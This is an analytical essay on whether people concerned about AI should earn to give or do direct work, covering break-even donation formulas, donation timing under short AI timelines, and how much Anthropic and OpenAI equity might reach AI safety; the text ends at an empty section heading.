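# Earning to Give versus Direct Work under Short AI Timelines and AI Lab Equity Wealth

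## How the choice between donating and direct work is made

People who want advanced AI to go well can do direct work, meaning a job that itself advances the cause, such as safety research, policy work or running a nonprofit. Or they can earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the income, so that other people can do the direct work. Before AI became a concern, people made this choice by comparing salaries, skills and charities over a whole career. Two developments have changed this comparison. Many people in the field now expect AI that can do most human intellectual work within years rather than decades. And the founders and staff of AI companies, above all Anthropic, hold shares worth many billions of dollars that they have pledged to charity.

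80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, began promoting earning to give in 2011. Its current page on the subject, *Earning to give*, defines it as taking a job that does no harm and pays more than the person would otherwise earn, then giving a large share of the salary (typically 20 to 50%) to highly effective organisations that need the money. As precedents, the page mentions John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who told his followers in the eighteenth century to gain, save and give all they could, and Friedrich Engels, who took a management job in textiles to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*.

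Earning to give is not 80,000 Hours' top recommendation, although the organisation became well known for it and many people still think it is. *How to make a difference*, a chapter of the 80,000 Hours career guide, treats earning to give mostly as a "baseline" for people to use by working out how much good their donations could do, then looking for a job that would do more. On this view, earning to give suits people who fit a high-earning career and have no equally good direct option, or who care about a cause that is unusually short of money. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would narrow its focus to careers that help the world through the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it thinks most of the best opportunities are now there.

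Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston, has tried both earning to give and direct work. In 2012 he could earn about $250,000 at Google and give away half, nearly enough to pay two nonprofit chief executives the $65,000 salary that 80,000 Hours took as typical. In 2022 he left for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for new pandemics in wastewater. He now donates much less, but thinks he does much more good than he would by donating to the project, because it seems to him far shorter of talent than of funding.

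### The break-even donation

A donor who gives *D* dollars in a year does *D* × *v* of good, where *v* is the marginal value of a dollar, meaning the good one more dollar does given what everyone else already gives.

If someone turns down a direct-work job, the employer will probably hire someone else, so a worker who takes the job adds only the difference between their own output, *W*, and that of the next-best hire, *R*. Most people in direct work can still donate some amount, *d* dollars, so their total is (*W* − *R*) + *d* × *v*.

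*Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the naive comparison as taking your own impact in each job and subtracting that of whoever would hold the job instead. The donor's side also needs this adjustment, but the person who would otherwise have the job at Google probably gives away very little, so the subtraction barely reduces *D*.

The break-even donation, *B*, is the sum at which the two options do equal good:

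*B* = *d* + (*W* − *R*) ÷ *v*

Anyone who could give more than *B* should earn to give, and anyone who would give less should take the direct job.

In an example with invented numbers, $1,000 given to the best available charity buys one unit of good. A researcher would produce 400 units a year at a safety nonprofit and donate $10,000 a year from the salary, while the runner-up for the job would produce 280 units. The difference of 120 units is worth $120,000 in donations, and adding the researcher's own $10,000 makes *B* $130,000. A software job would therefore be the better choice if it let the researcher donate $200,000 a year, but not if it allowed only $90,000.

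The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. If the runner-up would produce 390 units, *B* falls to $20,000. If nobody else could do the job, the employer would leave it empty and keep the money, so the right thing to subtract is the cost of the post. At $110,000 a year, that puts *B* at $300,000. And if *v* halves while everything else stays put, the original $130,000 becomes $250,000. (That last assumption is generous. Whatever changes the value of money may well change the value of labour too.)

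Nobody observes *W* or *R* directly, so the usual advice is to ask employers. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who could give $30,000 a year ask an employer whether it would rather have the money or have them on staff with no donation. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in draft notes on the same choice, pointed out that employers have a reason to prefer the hire, because they are sure of an employee's labour but have no assurance that the person would donate to them rather than to a rival, or donate at all. Employers also answer in terms of what a dollar is worth to them, so if the donor knows of a charity that would do twice as much with the money, the true break-even sum is lower than the employer's figure.

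The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, questioned 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, the movement from which much of this thinking comes. It asked how much money would make them indifferent between their first and second choice for a typical post. The average answer was $88,737 for a junior hire and $455,278 for a senior one. These are estimates of (*W* − *R*) ÷ *v*, though for a whole hire rather than a year of work. Spread over three years, an arbitrary period I chose because the question gave none, they come to about $30,000 and $150,000 a year.

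The figures are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates. The averages are well above the typical answer, responses differed by factors of a hundred or more, and some respondents told Rethink Priorities that the questions were too hard. Most respondents also ran community-building and funding organisations rather than AI safety labs.

### Replaceability

People in this field call subtracting *R* the replaceability argument. The standard illustration is a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would have performed most of them, so the surgeon's real contribution is much smaller than a hundred lives.

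In its early years 80,000 Hours sometimes put this too strongly, suggesting that a worker's direct impact is typically close to zero, and it later apologised. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), its cofounder Benjamin Todd accepted that a worker's true impact is less than it looks, but pointed out that nobody knows how much less. An employer may find no one else at the same salary, or the top candidate may be far better than the second. The runner-up also goes on to do something else, perhaps at another good organisation, which is a benefit the simple formula leaves out. Todd still thought replaceability counted in favour of earning to give, but only weakly. He gave more weight to two other considerations: some people are unusually good at earning, and donors can switch causes much more easily than workers can.

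### Comparative advantage

Christiano's notes avoid some of the guesswork by comparing two people. Suppose you do direct work worth *V* a year and could earn a salary *S* elsewhere. If you took that job, you could use *S* to hire people like Alice, who earns *S′* in an unrelated job and would produce *V′* in yours. You could hire *S* ÷ *S′* of them, and together they would produce *V′* × *S* ÷ *S′*. This exceeds *V* only if *V′* ÷ *S′* is greater than *V* ÷ *S*. Switching is therefore better only if Alice has a comparative advantage in the direct work, meaning that she produces more of it per dollar of forgone salary than you do.

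Donations may attract fewer talented researchers than a popular argument for earning to give implies. The argument is that a talented graduate might earn $20 million over a career in finance or technology, enough to employ several researchers for life. Christiano asks why other people of the same ability, who could earn as much, would accept a researcher's wage. Some would because they love research, but they would want a job they find compelling, so money alone won't attract them. He also thought that people who care about a cause work better in ways no employer can monitor. He tentatively concluded that the effective altruists of 2013 undervalued direct work.

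A group can use the same reasoning to divide its labour. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of a group of 30 people called Carlie and 30 called Dave. Each Carlie can either produce 3 units in direct work or donate $4, and each Dave can either produce 1 unit or donate $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn to give, their $60 pays for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all the Daves, who together produce only 60 units. So the Daves should earn to give, even though each Carlie could donate more.

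In practice, people rarely know who the Carlies are or what they will do next, and the arrangement only works if others respond to your choice. Another forum post, *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at*, goes further and argues that the concept misleads people more often than it helps, because they consider what they can supply but not what others need. For one person weighing a couple of offers, the break-even donation seems the safer guide, since it already accounts for demand through *v* and *R*.

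### Short of money or short of people

People often call a field "funding constrained" or "talent constrained". Christiano defines these terms by the marginal hire, roughly the least suitable person an organisation employs or the best one it hasn't yet hired. If that person is well suited to the work compared with their other options, the organisation is funding constrained, and a donor can help by funding more hires like them. If that person is a poor substitute or demands a very high wage, the organisation is talent constrained, and someone who would do the job well should probably do it.

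AI safety has too few people for some roles and far more applicants than places for others. In late 2025, MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise juniors held organisations back even where funding existed. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

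The same review found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so the selectors evidently don't consider the next applicant nearly as good. I therefore don't think the evidence shows that a junior applicant is almost perfectly replaceable, though the selectors may be wrong, since reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each. Still, a senior researcher whose post would otherwise stay empty has a much higher break-even donation than a junior one with a capable runner-up.

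Grantmaking is an extreme case. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. Without that grantmaker, he says, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Muehlhauser has posts to fill, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so his estimate warrants some caution. Because the money is delayed rather than lost, the grantmaker's contribution is the difference in value between spending $30 million now and spending it a year later, which could be small or enormous depending on what happens in that year.

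Donations still have value even if direct work does more good. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, complained in 2022 that people confuse the claim that direct work does more good than giving with the claim that giving does little good. Someone with no suitable direct job is choosing between donating money and spending it on themselves, so whether direct work does more good is irrelevant to their choice.

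### What short timelines means

People with short AI timelines believe that AI able to do most human intellectual work will probably arrive within about a decade, perhaps within a few years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. That date is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities and that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. Jack Clark of Anthropic has made a forecast with a similar date, putting the chance of automated AI research and development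 by the end of 2028 at 60%.

Automating AI research could lead to automating most intellectual work through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities rise very fast. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios. In the first, the companies are roughly right and AGI arrives around 2028 to 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

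A career plan that makes sense in one of these scenarios can be useless in another. Working up to a senior government post, or to a salary large enough to give away $300,000 a year, might take ten years, which is too long in the first scenario. But Todd thinks someone with that experience might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate, so he advises most young people against planning as if only the next three years counted. Established people have less to gain from further preparation, so they can reasonably concentrate on the short scenarios.

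Applicants can learn something about *W* and *R* from an employer, but nobody can tell them *v*. Both recent developments matter for *v* because the value of a dollar may change greatly before advanced AI arrives, and may change again if other donors start giving many times what they give today.

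## Whether money loses or gains value as advanced AI approaches

The value of a donated dollar might fall to zero when advanced AI arrives. If AI goes badly enough, nobody will be left to help, and if it goes very well, nobody may need help. In either case unspent money will have done no good, so donors should spend it beforehand. ScienceMon (2025) gave this argument in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* as a reason to donate aggressively to global health now. The argument is stronger for AI safety, because a donation can only influence how AI turns out if someone spends it before the outcome is clear.

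The argument assumes that money will buy nothing worthwhile after AGI. Tristan Cook, replying to ScienceMon, guessed that this was right. He thought the most likely result of AGI was that humans would lose power or die out, and that even good outcomes would probably be too strange for private wealth to work as it does now.

### What a deadline does to a career plan

Suppose a graduate plans to give $20,000 in the first year of work and 10% more each year after that. Over 30 years, the donations add up to about $3.3 million. If advanced AI ends the plan after seven years, they total about $190,000, less than 6% of the 30-year total, because most of the money would have come from the later, better-paid years.

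Direct work that needs long training loses just as much. Someone who planned six years of study followed by 24 years of research gets only one year of research before the same seven-year deadline, about 4% of the research they planned. Someone who already earns well, or who could start a useful job next month, keeps seven years out of 30, or about 23%. A deadline therefore favours whichever option produces results soonest, which could be either donating or direct work. For someone who could do either today, this year's break-even donation stays the same unless the deadline also changes how much a dollar achieves relative to a year of work.

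The main difference between earning to give and direct work is that money can be saved. A donor can hold this year's donation until 2029, but a researcher can't save this year's working time for later, so the donor also has to decide when to give.

### Spending a fixed sum before an unknown date

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, answers this question for his own savings. He had put much of the money he made at a technology startup into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account to which donors give irrevocably and from which they can recommend grants later, with no required payout rate. He now earns little, so the fund may hold most of what he will ever give.

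His model assumes that money stops mattering at "the singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world. If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early donations can have effects that compound, later ones benefit from better information, and he isn't sure which matters more.

Dickens doesn't know the date, so he divides the fund among the possible dates according to their probability. Suppose the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten. Half the fund follows the five-year plan, which spends 20% of that half each year, and the other half follows the ten-year plan, which spends 10% of it each year. Together they come to 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. In general, if *p*(*t*) is the probability that the singularity comes in year *t*, the share of the original fund to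 give in year *T* is

*a*(*T*) = Σ *p*(*t*) ÷ *t*, adding up over every *t* from *T* onwards.

The shares add up to 100% because the donor assigns each possible date a portion of the fund equal to its probability and spends that portion by that date. The shares start high and fall. In the example, the average date is seven and a half years away, and a donor who planned only for that date would give 13% a year rather than 15%, because early dates raise the first year's share by more than late dates lower it. With a median of seven years and a smooth spread of dates around it, Dickens gets about 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

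The drawback of hedging this way is that a quarter of the money will still be unspent if the singularity comes in year five. Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, because each year without a singularity changes the odds.

The model is best for showing how uncertainty about the date should affect an existing plan. It can't show whether giving early is better than giving late, because Dickens assumes the even spread from the start. He also leaves out investment returns and the possibility of a slow transition in which money still matters for years.

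*Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens, 2020) found that giving later is better in the simplest model, where nobody else spends anything on the problem and the movement doesn't grow. The more other people's spending grows, the better giving now looks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) found that under plausible assumptions, shorter timelines directly imply faster spending on AI safety research.

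In models that treat all AI safety money as a single fund, the recommended spending rate has ranged from 5% to 35% a year, with the highest rates where timelines are short and making AI safe is hard. In practice, several donors each decide how fast to give, so the best choice for one depends on how the others will respond, and a schedule that suits the whole field can be wrong for an individual donor.

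### How much the money could grow

*Investing to Give*, a report by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, compares giving now with giving in ten years by multiplying three factors: how much the investment grows, how likely the money is to reach good projects, and how good the best projects will be then relative to now. If the product is greater than one, waiting is better.

The answer depends heavily on the rate of return. At 5% a year after inflation, money grows by 28% in five years, so waiting is a mistake if a dollar's value falls by more than about a fifth in that time. At 50% a year, money grows more than sevenfold, and waiting is a mistake only if a dollar loses more than 86% of its value. At 100% a year, money grows 32-fold and the threshold is almost 97%.

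All three rates come from an argument in the comments on Dickens's 2026 post. Dickens generally assumes 5%, which is too small to change his results much. A commenter, OscarD, thought 50 to 100% a year was reasonable for hedge funds that bet on AI, based on their record. He added that if AI, robotics and semiconductors make up about 3% of the world's capital now and grow to most of it, simply owning those industries would return about 30 times the money over a decade or so.

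Dickens objected that a few spectacular years are no reason to expect more of them. Other investors can see the same record, so prices should already reflect it unless the investor knows something the market doesn't. He also cited research showing that stocks that do very well for three to five years tend to underperform the market afterwards, and that successful mutual funds tend to return to average performance.

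Dickens is right about the record. OscarD's other argument is better, but a 30-fold gain over ten years is only about 40% a year, and today's shareholders wouldn't get all of it, because companies issue new shares and new companies take part of the growth. Still, anyone who expects AGI around 2030 already disagrees with the market, so 5% seems too low for that person. The trouble is that the belief that justifies a high return also brings the deadline closer. (OscarD also conceded that these funds are hard to get into without being very wealthy, which rules out most people who earn to give.)

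There is also a real chance of a crash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude and said they would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the big AI safety funders are heavily exposed to AI, so they might all lose money together. Another comment was that this may not matter much, because funding would be worth much less after a crash. That is plausible if a crash means that dangerous AI is further off, though organisations that had hired expecting the money would still have to pay their staff.

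### Saving for the intelligence explosion

There may be a period before money stops being useful when AI is transforming the world but people can still affect where it leads. In the discussion of ScienceMon's question, Jackson Wagner thought donors would probably be richer in that period and know better what to fund. But everyone else would also be richer and better informed, and fewer important problems would lack money.

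An earlier forum post, *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now*, concluded that donors should invest if they think a gradual arrival of AGI is more likely than a sudden one, since they could earn unusually large returns and still have time to use them. If a sudden arrival is more likely, it recommended donating now or training as an alignment researcher.

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, go further. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (July 2026), a conversation about early-stage research, they argue that AGI isn't a hard deadline for giving, and that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. They think investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the original sum by then, and that the market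 hasn't priced this in.

The more novel part of the argument is that money could buy much more work later than it does now. Today a safety organisation that receives ten times its budget can't do ten times the work, because it has to find, hire and train people first. If AI systems can fully replace those people, a donor could pay for the equivalent of thousands of researchers almost at once and direct them to AI interpretability (working out what goes on inside AI models), defences against engineered pandemics, or neglected areas of philosophy. MacAskill and Davidson also expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions do.

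If this is right, money gains value relative to human labour, and the break-even donation falls. A person might then do more good by having a large sum to give during the intelligence explosion than by doing direct work in the years before it. But Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, probably because the best current projects can absorb all of a $50,000 annual donation, while a donor with $5 billion would soon be funding much worse ones.

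The most obvious thing to buy is compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Some people who study AI safety philanthropy would spend most of the available money on compute during the intelligence explosion, to run AI researchers and experiments, because existing nonprofits could use only a small part of the total. They also want donors to give those nonprofits more now. They aren't certain that donors will be able to buy compute during the intelligence explosion, or use it for valuable safety work.

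An economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives some idea of what extra safety compute might achieve. An AI company divides its compute among customers, safety research and capabilities research, while a regulator limits how much customers lose. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic version, and from 25% to 14% in a more optimistic one.

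These reductions are very large, but they follow from Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody can yet check. The company in the model also uses compute it already has, whereas a donor would have to buy it, perhaps from companies that would rather keep it for their own research. The replaceability argument applies here too, because if the company responds by using less of its own compute for safety, the donor adds much less safety compute than they paid for.

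### Why rival donors and calendar time matter

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) replied to MacAskill in August on behalf of Manifund, a charity that runs a project-funding platform. In a draft Manifund had seen, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund puts the figure at 30 to 50%.

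Her main argument concerns other donors. Suppose a donor's impact depends on their share of all philanthropic funding. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the total. If they wait until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the wealth of people who hold shares in AI companies will also have grown tenfold. In her example, new donations have by then grown from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the donor who waited provides only 1% of them.

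This result depends on new donors arriving, not on the investment return. Without any growth, the donor would have $1 billion against roughly $100 billion, which is also 1%. The $100 billion is only an illustration, but on these assumptions any increase in the number of donors favours giving now, provided that the new donors are as heavily invested in AI as the person who waits. New donors are on the way. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Jeff Kaufman has argued that the expected Anthropic money is a reason for front-loading, or giving more now and less later than one otherwise would.

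MacAskill could reply that a 1% share may buy far more during an intelligence explosion than it does today. If new donors reduce someone's share to a fiftieth of what it was, but AI labour makes each percentage point a hundred times as useful, waiting still does twice as much good. No one knows either figure, even roughly. But the share argument removes the simplest reason for waiting, that the money will have multiplied.

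Carol N also argues that some things take time however much money there is. A new organisation has to work out what to do and earn outsiders' trust, and donors need practice, including reviewing their grants to see what worked. A commenter, Denkenberger, added physical preparations for disaster, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. Forethought reports that MacAskill similarly worries that good philanthropy on a large scale may depend on real-world learning that no amount of AI labour can speed up. He also says that spending now on things that will help donors give well later often looks best. Carol N thinks this describes much of what donors would fund anyway.

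MacAskill and Carol N disagree more about how much there is to fund today. MacAskill estimates that good opportunities could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N thinks donors could put more than that to good use, and points to US elections, where she expects candidates and their supporters to spend $20 billion in 2026. Spending on that scale shows that politics can absorb the money, but not that another $100 million would do much good.

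Her remaining objection is that people may have little influence left by the time AI can fully replace human workers. Giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars and asking them to solve alignment sounds to her like letting AI take over. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Denkenberger quotes in the comments, expects that by then humanity will either have lost or be winning and have plenty of funding, so the best chances to make a difference will have passed. He adds that investing in AI may speed up the problem the donor wants to solve.

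Some of this disagreement is about values. Carol N thinks MacAskill cares more about reaching one of the best futures than about preventing extinction, because he sees huge differences between the futures in which humanity survives. Donors who share that view have more reason to wait, because the choices that separate a good future from a superb one may come late. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an October conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, also discusses obstacles to the best futures other than AI takeover. Donors who mainly want to prevent a takeover have little reason to hold most of their money until one might already be under way.

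Under Dickens's model, a donor would spend about 20% of the fund in the first year and roughly half by the end of 2029. That is much closer to Manifund's figure than to MacAskill's, but the model leaves out high returns and AI labour, MacAskill's main reasons for waiting. On present evidence, Manifund's figure seems closer to right for donors mainly concerned with AI safety, though a billionaire could reasonably keep a substantial reserve for compute.

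### Money after AGI

A more extreme claim is that money will matter most after AGI arrives. If AI does all the work, people will no longer be able to earn a living, and those who already own capital will own nearly everything. Caleb Maresca, in another reply to ScienceMon, suggested that a donor who had saved could then help billions of people without work or savings. The donor could perhaps also help animals, whose treatment might not improve just because humans were doing well.

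The essay *Dos Capital* lists what must happen for the owners of capital to end up with almost everything. AI and robots must replace all labour, and humans must survive, remain the main owners of capital and keep control of their own decisions. Governments must not redistribute much of the wealth, and everyone must respect property claims indefinitely, however large. *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the last condition, calling it a failure of imagination to suppose that shares in OpenAI will one day be exchangeable for moons and galaxies. MacAskill's plan requires much less, since money has to keep its value through the intelligence explosion but not forever afterwards.

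For people choosing a career, the claim is an argument for getting rich before AI takes the well-paid jobs. *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?* is by a military officer who could try for a £250,000 finance job or manage operations at a nonprofit. The officer proposes to earn and invest now and give later, but only because they have no clear path into alignment or governance work. One reply was that if the premises are right, AI safety will most need both money and work in the next five to ten years.

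Another commenter calculated that someone who started with £50,000 and saved £110,000 a year from an income of £300,000 for four years, with a 10% return on investments, would have about £635,000 at the end of 2030. That would put them at around the 92nd percentile of wealth in the UK, which is comfortable but gives them little power over what happens next. Tax also favours donating over saving in an ordinary account. One commenter estimated that UK tax relief would let someone who earned £250,000 and lived on £45,000 donate about £185,000 a year, whereas another had estimated that the same person would have only about £110,000 left after tax and living costs.

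## How much AI lab equity will reach AI safety, and when

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting the shares it owes to staff and others. At that price, the pledges by Anthropic, its employees and its founders to charity and other public benefit are worth nearly $250 billion. Most of this money isn't meant for AI safety, and most of it can't move before the spring of 2027.

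### From a share to a working charity

Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares, which vest (become theirs in stages) over several years. Employees can pledge some of these shares to charity, and Anthropic then adds shares of its own, called an equity match. About half the staff take part.

Anthropic offered staff who joined by 2024 a 3-to-1 match on up to half of their equity. Later hires get a 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter. The plan documents that Anthropic filed for the listing give the same two ratios, according to Canelakes. Suppose two employees each have 10,000 shares and pledge as many as the match covers. The earlier hire pledges 5,000 and Anthropic adds 15,000, so charities get 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million at the listing price. The later hire pledges 2,500 and Anthropic adds 2,500, so charities get 5,000 shares, worth $415,000.

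Many of these shares go into donor-advised funds, and the Associated Press names Daffy as one provider that works with Anthropic. The funds have no deadline for making grants. They can give to 501(c)(3) organisations, which are US charities that can take tax-deductible gifts, but mostly cannot give to groups that lobby freely.

Anthropic pays its side of the match in Class N shares, which have no voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, these shares generally become ordinary Class A shares when an outside buyer acquires them. A charity should therefore be able to sell them at the market price.

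First, though, the lockup has to end. This is the period after a listing in which insiders may not sell most of their shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and Canelakes give the main dates:

- On the first day of trading, staff, former staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares.
- Another 303 million shares come free on 15 December and again on 5 January 2027, then 353 million on 19 January and again on 2 February.
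- About 1.7 billion follow on the second full trading day after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, with further releases roughly every two weeks after each set of results.
- Most holders are free after 180 days at the latest, around 17 May 2027.
- The founders can sell some shares at about the same time, but may have to keep the rest until 18 November 2027.

Many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring. After that, someone has to sell the shares, choose a charity and make the grant, and the charity has to hire people. Large sums from staff will therefore probably start to reach charities in the second half of 2027, and most of the founders' money will probably arrive no earlier than 2028. If AGI arrives in 2028, much of this money will come too late to fund research beforehand.

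### What Anthropic and its founders have promised

In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, about 847 million, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, puts the next threshold at about $124.50 a share. At that price, another 2% would be worth about $42 billion.

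Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company rather than a charity and so can give in different ways. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people, with workers who lose out to AI as its main example. It rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund could make grants to outside AI safety organisations, but Anthropic says it keeps its own safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. The fund has no timetable and no stated plan to support outside safety work, so it is sensible to assume for now that little of the fund's money will reach AI safety, although 5% of the fund would still be $3.5 billion.

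Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price. In its S-1, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money or when.

The co-founders have less need than many founders to keep their shares for voting control. A company they own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits, so they can give away most of their ordinary shares without losing those votes.

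All these sums depend on the share price, which opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. Each $1 change in the price changes the combined value of the three pools by about $3 billion.

| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Staff pledges and match | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 (early trading) | $80bn | $76bn | $128bn |
| $87.64 (23 November) | $74bn | $70bn | $118bn |
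| $83 (listing) | $70bn | $66bn | $112bn |
| $16.60 (80% below listing) | $14bn | $13bn | $22bn |

The staff figures are TechCrunch's estimates. Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares, worth about $53 billion at $95 each, to match pledges made before 30 September, and TechCrunch inferred that staff had pledged about $23 billion. If so, about $15 billion of the pledges would be matched 3-to-1 and $8 billion 1-to-1. TechCrunch's headline total of $156 billion adds the Public Benefit Fund but leaves out the founders.

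### The OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds an even larger pool of equity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's tax filing for the end of 2025, when it held about $140 billion of OpenAI equity (a stake of roughly 26%) and rights to another $27 billion of shares.

*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a much higher price for the company. At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion. New investors may have diluted the stake since October 2025, but this figure leaves out the rights to further shares.

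The OpenAI Foundation gave away only $41 million in 2025. It has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is a big increase, but still only about half a percent of its stake a year. Its priorities include disease research and reducing the harms of AI. Giving 1% of its stake to AI safety would provide about twice what the field receives from all donors in 2026, so a small change in the foundation's plans could matter more than thousands of people earning to give.

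### How earlier forecasts fared

In early 2025, when rumours valued Anthropic at $60 billion, one forecast circulating among effective altruists assumed that founders and staff owned 30% of it, that half of this had vested, and that 20% of them would donate 20% of their equity over four years:

$60 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = $90 million a year

A 1-to-1 match would raise the $90 million estimate to $180 million, and a 3-to-1 match would raise it to $360 million. The estimate's author called it conservative, but a commenter replied that its assumptions about donors were very optimistic. In December 2025 another forecaster guessed that Anthropic staff would give only $250 million to $1 billion in all, most of it early. Others pointed out that this guess left out the match and the founders' pledge.

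Most of the error in the $90 million figure comes from the valuation, which has since risen 25-fold. With everything else unchanged, the same calculation now gives $2.25 billion a year, or $9 billion over four years. Staff have pledged about $20 billion at the listing price, before matching, so the forecast was also too low about generosity, but only by a factor of about two. (Both forecasts were about money given, though, and the staff figures are still mostly promises.)

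### The part that might go to AI safety

Before the listing, someone who studies AI safety philanthropy estimated what share of Anthropic's value would eventually pay for good AI safety work. The calculation has a term each for founders, staff and outside investors:

(10% × 17%) + (25% × 14%) + (65% × 5% × 70%) ≈ 7.5%

Founders own about 10% of the company, and 17% of their share goes to good AI safety work. Staff own about 25%, and 14% of their share goes to such work. Investors own the other 65%. AI safety philanthropists hold 5% of the investors' share and spend 70% of that on good safety work. The estimator rounded the total down to 7%, which is $105 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. This total excludes safety work that the estimator considers useless.

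The listing supports the founders' term. If 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion, their full stake is worth $140 billion, or a little over 9% of the company.

The estimate that staff equity will provide $52 billion for good AI safety work, or 3.5% of the company, now looks much too high. The estimator thought staff had pledged 65% of their equity, about 16% of the company. On TechCrunch's figures, staff have pledged about 1.4% of the company, and Anthropic's match adds 3.3%. About three quarters of those shares would have to go to good AI safety work to reach the estimate. The estimator's own figures (14% out of 65%) imply a little over a fifth, which would provide $14 billion. Staff could still pledge more, or give shares outside the match.

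The investors' term is the hardest to check because its 5% is a guess. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic and reportedly moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. But they also fund global health and animal welfare, so 70% may be too high even for donors like them.

The table shows the original estimate before rounding down, a version that uses the listing's figures for founders and staff, and a pessimistic version. In the pessimistic version, the founders give half of what they pledged, founders and staff each direct a tenth of their giving to good AI safety work, and AI safety philanthropists own 1% of the investors' shares instead of 5%.

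| Source of money | Original percentages | With the listing's figures | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | $25.5bn | $23.8bn | $5.6bn |
| Staff and match | $52.5bn | $14.3bn | $6.6bn |
| Investors | $34.1bn | $34.1bn | $6.8bn |
| Total | $112.1bn | $72.2bn | $19.0bn |

The decimals are there only to make the columns add up. A total between $20 billion and $70 billion seems more reasonable than $105 billion, but changing two or three guesses can move the total by tens of billions.

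### Compared with what the field spends

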